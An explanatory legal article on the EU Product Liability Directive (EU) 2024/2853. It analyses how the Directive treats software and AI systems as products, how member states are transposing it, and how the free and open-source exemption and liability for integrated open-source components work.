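# The free and open-source software exemption in the EU Product Liability Directive (EU) 2024/2853

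## How the Directive makes software a product, and when it takes effect

The free and open-source software exemption is in Article 2(2) of the European Union's product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) ("the Directive"). The Directive makes manufacturers pay for the harm their defective products cause, whether or not they were careless, and it counts software, including artificial intelligence (AI) systems, as a product. The exemption excludes free and open-source software if its development or supply is not part of a commercial activity. Free and open-source software is software whose makers share the source code openly and which anyone may freely access, use, modify and redistribute.

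The European Parliament and the Council signed the Directive on 23 October 2024. It replaces the 1985 Directive (85/374/EEC). EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 8 December 2024 as the day it entered into force, but a directive takes effect through national law, so each member state must enact its own rules to achieve what the Directive requires, a step known as transposition. The new rules apply only to products that come onto the market from 9 December 2026.

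### Liability without fault

Under the ordinary law of negligence, someone whose heater catches fire has to show that the manufacturer did something a careful manufacturer would not have done, and the evidence is usually in the manufacturer's own files. No-fault liability removes this requirement. Under Article 10(1) of the Directive, the claimant must prove only that the product was defective, that the claimant suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. If the claimant proves all three, a company that followed every good practice in its industry is still liable unless it can establish one of the defences in Article 11. The Directive's recitals, the numbered paragraphs before the articles, explain the rules and guide courts in interpreting them but contain no rules of their own. Recital 2 justifies liability without fault as the only adequate way to share the risks of modern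 technological production fairly.

Only natural persons have a right to compensation under the Directive. A firm whose production line stops because of a faulty program has no claim, although an insurer that has paid an injured person can take over that person's claim. Claims in contract or negligence remain available under national law. Article 15 forbids contract terms and national laws that limit or exclude liability to the injured person. Claimants have three years to sue from the day they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the party liable. Their right ends ten years after the product came onto the market, or after 25 years if the injury was slow to appear, unless they have sued by then.

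### From movable things to software

The 1985 Directive defined a product as any movable thing, plus electricity, and did not mention software. A boiler with faulty firmware was clearly a movable thing, so its manufacturer was liable for the whole device, including the code. But a downloaded program comes with no physical object, and lawyers disagreed about whether it was a product or something closer to a service or to information. According to Recital 3 of the 2024 Directive, new technologies had led to "inconsistencies and legal uncertainty", in particular over the meaning of "product".

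Under Article 4(1), a product is still any movable, but the term now "includes electricity, digital manufacturing files, raw materials and software". (A digital manufacturing file is a template that drives a machine, such as the design file for a 3D-printed part.) Article 4 does not define software, but recital 13 lists operating systems, firmware, computer programs, applications and AI systems as examples. Under the same recital, software is a product however it is supplied, whether it is stored on the user's device, accessed through a network or the cloud, or sold as a service, where the user gets access to a program running on the company's own machines.

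Cloud software needed that clarification most, because recital 17 keeps services as such outside the Directive and a cloud program looks much like a service. If a defendant objected that only a recital mentions the cloud, the argument would seem weak, because the article itself does not limit how software must reach its user and the recital only makes this explicit.

Recital 13 also states that information is not a product, so the Directive does not cover the content of media files or e-books, or "the mere source code of software". The recital addresses software that can cause damage "through its execution", which source code cannot do unless someone runs it. It is less clear whether the trained parameters of an AI model are information or a product.

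Who is liable for a software product depends on the definition of manufacturer in Article 4(10), which covers any person or company that develops, manufactures or produces a product, including for its own use. It also covers those who have someone else design or make the product, and those who present themselves as its manufacturer by putting their own name or trademark on it. Recital 13 treats software developers as manufacturers, along with providers of AI systems as defined in the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence.

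Under Article 11, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. "Placing on the market", as Article 4(8) defines it, means making a product available on the Union market for the first time. "Making available on the market", defined in Article 4(7), means supplying a product for distribution, consumption or use in the Union "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays for it. "Putting into service" covers products, such as lifts or machinery, that are first used before anyone has placed them on the market.

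Price alone therefore does not determine whether software has been placed on the market. A company that gives away an app in the course of its business has still placed it on the market, and recital 26 gives the example of products supplied in a sponsoring campaign. Someone who merely uses another's software does not supply it to anyone. In *Neue Produkthaftung*, an article for small Austrian businesses, Januschewsky (2026) discusses a tax adviser who drafts letters to clients with ChatGPT. In Januschewsky's view, this does not make her a manufacturer, though she is still liable for mistakes in the letters under the rules that applied before. The Directive does not define "commercial activity", a term on which the exemption also depends.

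### Defect, damage and proof

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it is less safe than people have a right to expect, or less safe than Union or national law requires. Recital 30 bases the first test on the expectations of the public at large, not on fitness for use, so a translation app can produce clumsy sentences without being defective. A court must weigh circumstances including the product's foreseeable uses, its cybersecurity, its effect in combination with other products, and any ability to keep learning after release. Under recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for behaviour that causes harm. A later, better version does not by itself show that the earlier one was defective.

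Article 6 limits the kinds of damage that count:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health;
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property that its owner uses exclusively for professional purposes;
- destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use for professional purposes.

The last two items treat mixed use differently. If a defective program ruins a laptop used for both work and private life, the laptop is covered, but any files on it that were used even partly for work are not. Recital 22 excludes such data to limit the number of lawsuits. According to recital 20, someone who can restore lost files from a back-up at no cost has not necessarily suffered a material loss.

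Pure economic loss, meaning money lost without any injury or damage to property or data, does not give rise to a claim under the Directive. Under Recital 24, neither do breaches of privacy or discrimination. This excludes much of what people fear from AI systems. For example, a manufacturer is not liable under the Directive merely because its model wrongly rejects a loan application or leaks a customer's records, although this may break other laws. Where the Directive does cover the damage, compensation includes all the material losses that result from it, and pain and suffering as far as national law allows.

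Most claimants could still struggle to prove that software was defective, so two articles make this easier. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can have the court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. Under Article 10, the court presumes that the product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose that evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, or if an obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the damage. The court also presumes that the defect caused the damage if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with the defect.

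A further presumption, in Article 10(4), matters most for AI. If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect or the causal link is likely. Recital 48 gives machine learning as an example of such complexity and adds that the claimant need not explain how the AI system works or why this makes the case hard to prove. The defendant may rebut all of these presumptions, so they lighten the claimant's burden of proof but do not shift it to the defendant.

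### The start date and the missing day

Article 22 of the Directive gives member states until 9 December 2026 to bring their national laws into force. Article 21 repeals the 1985 Directive from the same day but keeps it in force for products that reached the market or went into service earlier, regardless of when they cause harm. For example, a device placed on the market in November 2026 stays under the old rules even if it injures someone in 2029.

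As first published, neither the new rules nor the old ones covered products placed on the market or put into service on 9 December 2026. Article 2(1) applied the new rules to products placed on the market or put into service "after 9 December 2026", which means from 10 December, while Article 21 kept the old rules for products from before 9 December. Recital 63 suggests that the new rules were meant to cover 9 December, since it excludes only products from before that day.

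The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), published in the Official Journal on 7 May 2026, closed the gap by changing "after 9 December 2026" to "after 8 December 2026". The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* makes the same change in other language versions, including Greek. Some texts still have the old wording, such as the official summary of the law, the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

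The cut-off is harder to apply to software than to physical goods. A product is placed on the market when it is first made available, but the Directive does not spell out whether a software "product" is the version or the individual copy. If it is the version, a program released in 2025 would stay under the old rules even for people who download it in 2027, whereas if it is the copy, those downloads would fall under the new rules.

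Under Recital 39, a product counts as new once someone has substantially modified it and supplied it again. Roughly, a modification is substantial if it is large enough, under safety law or the Directive's own test, to change what the product is or how dangerous it is. Recital 40 extends this to updates and to AI systems that change through continuous learning. A sufficiently large update after 8 December 2026 would therefore seem to bring an old program under the new rules. This is not explicit in Article 2(1) or Article 21, and the courts will have to confirm it.

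### Which states have legislated

The latest count of all 27 member states, from late summer 2026, is in the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). It lists three states as having finished transposing the Directive: Hungary, whose parliament adopted its law on 16 December 2025, Lithuania (25 June 2026) and Croatia (7 July 2026). Twelve more had prepared draft legislation, and seven had taken first steps without publishing a draft. The firm knew of no public progress in the remaining five (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain).

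Germany, then among the twelve, has since passed its law. The government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026), sets out a new Product Liability Act. On the parliament's website, Hausding (2026) announced the vote for 8 October 2026 in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*. A press release from that week, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), reported that the Bundestag had passed the law. According to Januschewsky, it was published in the Federal Law Gazette on 27 October. At least four states, including Germany, had legislated by the beginning of December 2026.

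Austria is late in transposing the Directive. Its Ministry of Justice drafted a Product Liability Act 2026, which reached parliament on 23 October and was open for comment until 12 November. In Austria, a ministry's draft precedes the government's bill, and on 4 December Januschewsky found neither a government bill nor a vote on the parliament's website. The draft would replace the Austrian Act of 1988 entirely and apply to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. It is unclear whether parliament will keep that date. If it does and passes the Act in 2027, the Act would apply retroactively to products already on sale.

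### Suing a company in a state that is late

A directive binds the member states, and Article 24 expressly addresses this one to them. The Court of Justice of the European Union has long held that a directive cannot by itself impose obligations on private parties. A claimant in a state that misses the transposition deadline therefore cannot rely on Article 4(1) in court against a software company on 10 December 2026. The claim must rest on the existing national statute, which stays in force until the national parliament replaces it, even though the 1985 Directive behind it has been repealed.

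Once the deadline has passed, national courts must still interpret their existing law in line with the new Directive as far as they can without contradicting the statute. How much this helps a claimant depends on the wording of the old law. If a statute refers simply to movables, a judge can fairly easily interpret the term to include software.

Other gaps are harder to close. Austria's current Act, as reproduced in JUSLINE's *§ 1 PHG Haftung* (2017 version), grants compensation for death, injury and damage to a "körperliche Sache" (tangible thing) other than the product itself. A court could hardly call deleted family photographs a tangible thing. Claimants in Austria also currently bear 500 euros of property damage themselves. Januschewsky notes that this deduction disappears under the new rules, but a court could not easily remove it on its own. Disclosure raises a similar difficulty in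 Belgium, one of the states that still had only a draft in the summer. According to Reed Smith, the Belgian government acknowledges that Article 9 goes further than the country's existing rules on producing documents.

A claimant who loses because a member state has failed to transpose the Directive may be able to recover from that state, because EU law in some circumstances requires it to compensate for the resulting loss. The claimant would have to bring a second lawsuit, which has its own conditions. The delay still gives software companies little protection. Januschewsky advises Austrian firms not to rely on it, since the Directive largely dictates what the eventual law will contain.

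### How much the national laws may differ

Article 3 of the Directive provides for full harmonisation, meaning that member states may not set stricter or more lenient rules unless the Directive allows it. The main exception is Article 18, which under certain conditions lets member states withhold the defence that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude this defence, while Germany keeps it except for products of genetic engineering. A software company may therefore escape liability in Germany but be liable in Finland for the same undiscoverable defect.

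Some differences are not covered by any such permission. As of summer 2026, the Finnish and Swedish proposals word the "excessive difficulties" requirement in Article 10(4) less strictly, which could make it easier for claimants to benefit from the presumption. Reed Smith leaves open whether this wording is legitimate or breaches full harmonisation, and expects that judges may have to decide.

Article 19 of the Directive requires member states to publish final judgments of their appeal courts and highest courts in an accessible electronic format, and the Commission to collect them in a free public database, to help national courts interpret the rules consistently. The database may omit first-instance judgments that nobody appeals, and it will not include settlements. Because the new rules cover only products dating from 9 December 2026 onward, it will probably contain few judgments for some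 years. Article 20 requires the Commission to evaluate the Directive by 9 December 2030 and every five years after that. Its reports must cover the costs and benefits of transposition, a comparison with the countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, and the availability of product liability insurance.

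## Which open-source software is exempt

Article 2(2) of the Directive exempts software that is free and open-source and is developed or supplied "outside the course of a commercial activity". The definitions in Article 4 cover neither condition, so courts will have to rely mainly on recital 14. Most disputes about ordinary software will probably be about whether the activity was commercial.

### Free and open-source

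Recital 14 requires a licence that lets anyone freely use, change and redistribute the software. Software whose licence bans commercial use probably fails this test, even if its source code is public, because businesses lack that freedom. A program that costs nothing but whose source code is secret also fails.

The Directive does not address companies that use an open-source licence but give the code only to paying customers. The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on the cybersecurity of hardware and software, defines free and open-source software very similarly in Article 3(48), and the European Commission has published guidance on it. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of that guidance, reports that the Commission takes "openly shared" to mean publicly available, so sharing the code only with customers is not enough. The final guidance is somewhat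 broader than the draft. The Cybersecurity Coalition's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* reports that common ways of sharing code with the original project, or with those who build on it, can now satisfy the definition.

A developer whose software fails this condition is not automatically liable. A hobbyist who gives away a closed-source game cannot use Article 2(2), but she has not placed the game on the market either, because that requires a commercial activity.

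### Signs of a commercial activity

Recital 14 gives the firmest protection to people who write code. Developing or contributing to free and open-source software does not count as making it available on the market, and the recital attaches no exception. A programmer who fixes a bug in someone else's project is therefore not supplying that project, even if her employer pays her to do it.

Publishing software on an open repository, a website from which anyone can download code, does not count as supplying it on the market either, unless the publisher does so as part of a commercial activity. The recital applies the same exception to non-profit organisations, whose supply of such software is in principle not business-related. Both statements are circular as tests because they don't explain what "commercial activity" means. They still help developers, since a claimant must point to something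 more than a public download page.

The recital treats a supply as commercial if the supplier charges a price or uses personal data in certain ways. It sets no minimum price and makes no exception for developers who only want to cover their costs, so a volunteer who charges two euros for her program in an app store appears to be supplying it commercially.

Supplying software in exchange for personal data is commercial unless the developer uses the data exclusively to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability (its ability to work with other systems). A developer can therefore use crash reports to close a security hole without losing the exemption, but cannot use customer profiles for advertising. Usage statistics that help a developer decide which features to build are harder to classify, because they improve the software but not in any of the three permitted ways.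 The developer could argue that the recital covers only software supplied "in exchange for" data, and that users who can refuse and still run the program are not exchanging anything. This seems right as long as users really can refuse.

Software can also be commercial when its supplier charges nothing and collects no data, because under recital 26 a free supply can still have "an economic or business character". For example, a company might publish a free database program and collect no data, but hope that developers who get used to it will later rent the company's servers. If only a price or personal data can make the supply commercial, the program is exempt. Under recital 26, it looks more like a product given away in a sponsoring campaign. Recital 14 supports the company's case for exemption because it deals specifically with open-source software, but it does not present price and personal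 data as a complete list of the signs of commercial activity.

### Veedfald and publicly funded products

Recital 26 also gives the example of a product made for a publicly funded service. This closely matches the facts of *Veedfald*, a Danish case under the 1985 Directive. Henning Veedfald was due to receive a kidney from his brother at Skejby hospital in November 1990. According to the judgment, hospital staff prepared the kidney by flushing it with a fluid made for that purpose by the hospital's owner, a public authority. The fluid was defective and the transplant failed.

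The authority relied on Article 7(c) of the 1985 Directive, a defence for producers acting outside business. According to the text in the legal database Lexploria, the producer had to prove both that it had not made the product "for sale or any form of distribution for economic purpose" and that it had not made or distributed it in the course of its business.

In *Henning Veedfald v Århus Amtskommune* (2001), the European Court of Justice rejected this defence. According to Litigation Letter's *Public Funding No Defence To Defective Product Liability*, the court held that the defence did not cover a product that a hospital makes and uses for a specific medical service, even if public funds pay the full cost and the patient pays nothing. The hospital's work was also not charitable.

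Article 11 of the new Directive has no counterpart to Article 7(c). Non-business producers must now rely on never having placed the product on the market or put it into service. *Veedfald* remains useful for interpreting "commercial activity", because recital 26 adopts its result. A public health service that gives patients its own open-source app for calculating insulin doses could therefore be liable, even though the app is free and funded by taxes. A university that publishes research code is less likely to be liable, even if taxes fund the work, because it is not providing a service to whoever downloads the code and recital 14 names research as one of the reasons for the exemption.

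### "Developed or supplied"

The word "or" in Article 2(2) causes a different problem. Suppose volunteers write a program that controls home heating, and a company sells copies of it. Read literally, the exemption would cover the copies the company sells, because the volunteers developed the program outside a commercial activity. A customer whose house burns down because of a defect in the program would then have no claim under the Directive.

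Recitals 14 and 15 weigh against the literal reading. Recital 14 applies the Directive to software supplied for a price, and under recital 15 a manufacturer that builds non-commercial open-source software into its own product can be liable for it. Gerhard Wagner, a law professor in Berlin, also rejects the literal reading in *Next Generation EU Product Liability* (2024). He interprets the exemption as protecting private open-source developers, not a type of software. On this interpretation, a business that sells a software package for profit is liable for the open-source parts as well as for its own code.

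A court can reach Wagner's result by applying Article 2(2) to each defendant separately, based on what that defendant did. The volunteers wrote the program in their spare time, while the company supplied it as a business. A company trying to escape liability would object that a recital cannot override an article, but this approach does not require the recital to do so. The approach also fits the definitions in Article 4, under which a product reaches the market when it is supplied, not when its code is written.

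Wagner describes the exemption too narrowly when he says it covers software "developed and supplied" outside a commercial activity. The Directive says "developed or supplied", so the exemption applies if the supply is non-commercial, even if someone paid the programmers. Wagner's wording would exclude code that a company's employees wrote at work, even if the company published it without any business aim. The defence in the 1985 Directive did work this way, because a producer lost it by making the product in the course of business, whatever happened to the product afterwards.

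### What the exemption adds

Wagner doubts that the exemption was necessary. He argues that those who distribute products outside a commercial activity are already protected from liability, because Article 4(7) restricts "making available on the market" to commercial activities. The only flaw he sees is that Article 4(8), which defines "placing on the market", does not mention a commercial activity, although the defence in Article 11(1)(a) depends on that definition. In his view, the legislators could have fixed the definitions and left the exemption out.

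The final text does not have this flaw, because Article 4(8) builds on the term "making available", which already contains the commercial condition. Wagner is therefore wrong about the gap, but this strengthens his main point, because the volunteer has a defence with or without Article 2(2). Recital 14 even justifies the exemption by stating that such products are "by definition not placed on the market". The article on scope in the Commission's 2022 proposal excluded nuclear accidents but not open-source software, as EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* shows.

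The exemption could still affect who must prove what. The defence in Article 11(1)(a) puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer. Article 2(2) contains no rule on proof, and Article 10(1) does not list the commercial nature of the supply among the things a claimant must prove. National procedural law will probably have to fill this gap, and there are arguments for both sides:

- For the developer: Article 2(2) determines whether the Directive applies at all, and claimants usually have to show that the law they rely on covers their case.
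- For the claimant: Article 2(2) is an exception, and whoever relies on an exception usually has to prove it. The developer also knows far more about its own finances than the person it has injured.

The claimant's position seems stronger, because it would be odd if the manufacturer had to prove non-commercial supply under Article 11 while the claimant had to disprove it under Article 2. The burden of proof will make no difference to a volunteer who has plainly never earned anything from her code, but it could decide a case against a company with a complicated business model, where the evidence may be evenly balanced. The claimant in such a case might also want the court to order disclosure under Article 9, but the company could object that Article 9 does not apply until the court has found that the Directive does.

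The exemption may also leave developers more exposed to national legislation. Under recital 8, full harmonisation covers only matters within the Directive's scope. If Article 2(2) places a volunteer's software outside that scope, a member state could in principle introduce its own no-fault liability for it. The state could not do so if the software were within scope and the volunteer merely had a defence under Article 11. The Directive similarly leaves out property used only for business, and Wagner notes that national law has to fill that gap. Even without new national legislation, a careless volunteer can still be sued for negligence.

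### The Cyber Resilience Act and its guidance

The Cyber Resilience Act also applies only to supplies in the course of a commercial activity, but its recitals explain the term in more detail. Under recital 18, supplying free and open-source software is not commercial if the manufacturer does not monetise it, a rule the European Commission repeats on its website. How the software was developed or financed does not matter under the recital, so a company can pay a volunteer to add a feature to her free program without making the program a commercial product. Recital 15 lists signs of a commercial activity, such as using the software as a platform to sell other services, or charging more for technical support than it costs to provide.

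The Commission adopted its guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act on 27 July 2026. The guidance contains 67 practical examples, according to *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), an article on the independent website cyberresilienceact.eu. A court applying the Directive has good reason to consult the guidance, because both laws take their market definitions from a common EU template for product rules, and recital 12 of the Directive expressly calls for consistency with that template. It would also be hard for developers if the same download were commercial under one law and non-commercial under the other.

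But the guidance cannot bind that court. It is not binding even for interpreting the Cyber Resilience Act, since only the Court of Justice can interpret EU law authoritatively, as cyberresilienceact.eu points out. The sentence on monetisation also appears only in that Act, although the Parliament and the Council signed it and the Directive on the same day. A developer could argue that the legislators assumed the same meaning in the Directive, while a claimant could argue that they left the sentence out deliberately.

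An organisation that supports free software without placing it on the market may still be an "open-source software steward" under the Cyber Resilience Act, with lighter duties such as adopting a cybersecurity policy and reporting vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. The Directive has no such middle category, so if a court finds that the supply was not commercial, the injured person has no claim under the Directive against the developer. That outcome might make the court reluctant to follow the Commission's reading in a close case.

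### Four common cases

The easiest case is a volunteer who publishes a library, a collection of code for other programs to use, under an open-source licence on an open repository. She charges nothing, collects no data and sells nothing connected with it. The library is exempt even if thousands of businesses use it, because the test concerns her activity. The Directive does not mention donations, but a donation button should not change this, because a voluntary gift is not a price. According to Orrick, the Commission does not treat a donation link as a sign that the developer intends to make a profit, even if the donations exceed the costs.

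A foundation funded by donations is also exempt if everyone receives the same software whether or not they donate. If it provides security updates only to donors, their donations count as a price for those updates under the Commission's guidance, and a court would very likely treat them the same way under the Directive.

It is less clear whether the exemption applies when a foundation earns money through its software, for example when a search engine pays to be the default in the foundation's free browser. Under recital 18 of the Cyber Resilience Act, this is not commercial if the foundation is set up to spend everything left after costs on its non-profit aims. The Directive has no equivalent rule, and its recital 14 accepts that non-profit organisations can supply software commercially. A user harmed by the browser could reasonably argue that the foundation supplied it commercially.

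Many companies offer both free and paid editions of their software. The Directive clearly covers the paid edition. Open Source For You's *EU Clarifies CRA Rules For Non Commercial Open Source* reports that paid enterprise editions are also commercial under the Commission's guidance. But Orrick explains that the Commission does not consider a free "community version" to be on the market, even if its code is almost identical to the paid version's. A company has a steward's duties for the free version, while an individual has none.

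A court could adopt this distinction and ask only whether the injured person's own copy was free. It could instead find that the free edition advertises the paid one and therefore has the business character described in recital 26. The Directive better supports the second view for a company that finds most of its customers among the users of its free edition, because Article 4(7) expressly includes supplies free of charge. Until the Court of Justice decides the point, such a company cannot safely assume that its free edition is exempt.

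Where a developer gives the software away and charges for support, the exemption depends largely on whether people can get the software without the support. In the Commission's view, merely offering support, training or consultancy for separate purchase does not place the software on the market. Similarly, the Directive probably exempts an independent consultant who maintains a free program and charges an hourly fee to install it, since her customers pay for a service and not for the program. If a company sells a subscription that includes tested versions and updates, its subscribers are paying for software, and the Directive applies to what they receive. Whether it also applies to the free version that people download without subscribing is as uncertain as it is for a free edition.

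### "No warranty" clauses

Open-source licences usually state that the software comes "as is", without warranty, and that its authors are not liable for damage. Article 15 prevents a commercial supplier from using such a clause against an injured person. A company that sells an open-source program is liable for its defects even if the injured person is a customer who accepted the licence, or a passenger or neighbour who never saw it.

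A supplier might try to present the clause as a warning instead, but a standard "no warranty" clause does not identify a danger. Courts consider a product's labelling and instructions when they decide whether it is defective, so a notice that a program is not for medical use may affect how much safety the public can expect. Under recital 31, however, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer does not escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect.

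The licence's liability disclaimer can still be useful to an exempt developer. Article 15 does not apply to claims against her for negligence or breach of contract, so national law determines whether the disclaimer is valid. It is unlikely to work against people who never agreed to the licence, and such clauses are often unenforceable under national law in cases of gross negligence or deliberate harm. Article 15 also protects only the injured person, so businesses have some freedom to agree among themselves who ultimately bears the cost.

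## Who is liable when open-source software is built into a product

The exemption protects the volunteers who publish a free library, but not a company that builds the library into something it sells. Article 8(1) of the Directive makes that company, as the product's manufacturer, liable for the whole product, including the parts it did not make.

### How liability passes along the chain

An injured person must prove that the finished product, such as a heater, car or app, was defective and caused her damage, but she doesn't have to prove who wrote the code that failed. The manufacturer is also liable for damage caused by a defective component if its integration into the product was within the manufacturer's control.

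A component can be any tangible or intangible item that is part of a product or connected to it, or a digital service that the product needs to perform one of its functions. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) points out that software can be a component of other software. A company that sells an app is therefore the integrator of every outside library in it.

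A manufacturer controls the integration if it does the work itself, or authorises or consents to someone else doing it. It consents if it presents another company's component as part of its product. Recital 50 gives the example of a television advertised with a video app that the buyer must download from another company's website. If the app is defective, the manufacturers of the television and the app are both liable. Under recital 18, a manufacturer does not consent merely by making integration technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to forbid integration.

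Article 8(1)(b) makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable too, if that component made the whole product defective. The two manufacturers are then jointly and severally liable under Article 12(1), so the injured person can demand the full amount from either, but cannot collect it twice. If one is bankrupt, the other still owes the full amount.

Wagner thinks a component manufacturer is liable only if it controlled the integration itself ("No control, no liability"). The definition in Article 4(5) suggests otherwise, because it refers to the control of "the manufacturer of a product", whom Article 8(1)(b) distinguishes from the manufacturer of the component. On that reading, a company that sells an open-source library could be liable for a fire in a heater it didn't know existed. The company might be liable even on Wagner's reading, since an open-source licence gives everyone permission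 in advance to build the library into their products.

Under Recital 15 of the Directive, a manufacturer that builds a non-commercial developer's free software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects. The developer is not liable, because she never placed a product or component on the market. The manufacturer is liable even though the Directive does not cover the free software itself, because a component can be "any item" and the finished product, which the Directive does cover, is itself defective. Section 4(1) of the bill that the German government sent to the Bundestag puts the developer's protection into the law itself.

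If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. If there is neither, she can sue the fulfilment service provider, a company that stores and ships goods for others. *The New EU Product Liability Reform* (Michot and Kristensen, 2026) calls this a cascade. Distributors and some online platforms come next, but are liable only if they fail to name a responsible company, or their own supplier, within a month of being asked.

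### A fire that costs 40,000 euros

Suppose a company sells an internet-connected heater whose control program includes an open-source library. The library misreads the temperature sensor, the heater overheats, and the fire causes 40,000 euros of compensable damage to the owner's home. This sum does not include the heater. The owner cannot recover the heater's value from the library's supplier either, because Article 6 also excludes damage to a product caused by a component that the product's manufacturer built in.

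| Where the library came from | Whom the owner can sue under the Directive | Who finally bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | The heater maker | The heater maker |
| A large company that sells it | The heater maker, the library company or both | Mainly the library company, depending on national law and their contract |
| A small company whose customer waived recourse | The heater maker, the small company or both | The heater maker, if it is the one that pays the owner |
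| The owner, who installed it without the heater maker's consent | The library's supplier, if it is commercial; otherwise nobody | That supplier, or the owner |

A manufacturer that builds volunteers' open-source software into a heater cannot pay less by arguing that the volunteers made the mistake, because under Article 13(1) a third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. The exemption does prevent the heater's owner from also claiming against the volunteers under the Directive. If the manufacturer is insolvent, she depends on a national compensation scheme, which Article 8(5) allows but does not require.

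If the faulty library comes from a large company and the owner collects the 40,000 euros from the heater maker, Article 14 lets the heater maker seek reimbursement (recourse) from others liable for the same damage. National law decides how much it gets back. Section 15 of the German bill before the Bundestag divides the loss mainly by how much of it each side caused. If a court attributed 90% of the loss to the faulty library and 10% to the heater maker's poor testing, the heater maker would recover 36,000 euros and bear 4,000 itself.

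Under Article 12(2), an integrator has no right of recourse against a small software supplier if the integrator has waived that right by contract. The supplier must have been a micro or small enterprise when it placed the component on the market, which roughly means fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of at most ten million euros. The staff and finances of partner and linked companies count towards these limits, so a small subsidiary of a large group does not qualify.

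Kiefer and Herlitz (2025) write in *Liability for software under the new European Product Liability Directive* that the integrator is then solely liable, but this is true only between the two companies. Under recital 54, a waiver never limits liability to the injured person, so the owner can still demand all 40,000 euros from the small company. Article 12(2) does not settle whether the small company could then recover the whole sum from the heater maker. A court might infer such a right from the waiver, but a small supplier would be safer if the integrator also promised in the contract to reimburse it.

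If the owner installs a library that the heater maker neither integrated nor agreed to, the heater maker is not liable for it. If a business supplied the library, recital 36 allows a claim against that business, because the software is a product in its own right. The owner might argue that the heater maker was still in control, since Article 4(5) also counts the ability to supply updates as control. That reading would make manufacturers liable for almost anything people install on a connected device, and would leave little purpose for the limits on consent in recital 18. A court will probably ask who controlled the integration.

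The heater could still be defective for another reason, such as lacking a mechanical cut-off to prevent overheating whatever software it runs. The heater maker would then be liable for its own design, although the court could reduce the compensation if the owner was also at fault.

### When the component maker can blame the integrator

Under Article 11(1)(f), a component manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the product's design or the integrator's instructions made the product defective. For example, the heater maker may have told the library company to remove a routine that switches off the heater when the sensor stops responding, or it may have used a library meant for room thermostats to control a much more powerful heating element. In both cases, the heater maker owes the owner the full 40,000 euros and has no recourse under Article 14, because the library company is not liable.

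A company that publishes the same library for everyone will rarely be able to argue that a defect resulted from an integrator's instructions. It has a better chance of attributing the defect to the product's design, especially if its documentation warned against using the library in safety-critical devices. The warning would be evidence that the heater maker chose an unsuitable component, though it would not protect the heater maker against a claim by the owner.

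Open-source licences also let integrators edit the code. If the heater maker's engineers introduced the error, the library company can use the defence in Article 11(1)(c), which applies if the defect probably did not exist when the company placed the library on the market.

### Recourse against volunteers

Article 14 allows recourse only against "other economic operators liable pursuant to Article 8". Volunteers who supply software outside a commercial activity are not liable under Article 8, so a manufacturer that builds their software into a product cannot use Article 14 against them. It might still have a claim under national contract law, negligence law or rules on sharing losses.

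The heater maker's contract claim against the developer is weak because it paid nothing for the software. According to the Prototype Fund, a German funding programme for open-source software, the prevailing view in Germany is that making such software freely available is legally a gift. The developer is liable for defects only if she caused them intentionally or through gross negligence, or concealed them in bad faith, so an ordinary programming mistake is not enough.

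The heater maker could also argue that the volunteers were negligent towards the owner and should bear part of the loss. It would have to prove that the volunteers had been careless, which the owner did not have to prove against the heater maker. It would also have to persuade a court that people who publish general-purpose code owe a duty of care to everyone who buys a device containing it. Even if it won, the volunteers might be unable to pay.

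An integrator that wants a supplier to share the risk will usually have to pay for the software. A company that sells it a tested edition of the library, for example, is liable as a component manufacturer.

### Updates and abandoned projects

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it placed the product on the market. Article 11(2) removes this defence if the cause of the defect is within the manufacturer's control and is either software, including updates, or a lack of updates needed to keep the product safe. Under Article 4(5), a manufacturer has control while it can supply updates itself or through someone else.

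If the heater was safe when it went on sale in 2027, but a 2029 update installs a faulty new version of the library, the heater maker is liable for the resulting fire. It can also be liable if it sends no update after researchers find a dangerous flaw in the old version.

The heater maker's liability depends on whether it can supply an update, even if the volunteers have abandoned the project by then. The open-source licence allows it to repair the code itself or pay someone else to do so. This may be much harder for a manufacturer that uses closed-source code from a supplier that has gone bankrupt.

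The heater maker is also unlikely to succeed with the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect. Under Article 11(1)(e), that defence depends on scientific and technical knowledge throughout the period when the product is under the manufacturer's control. Recital 52 refers to the most advanced knowledge accessible, not to what the manufacturer knew. Once someone has reported the flaw publicly, a manufacturer that does not follow the project's security notices cannot rely on not having known about it.

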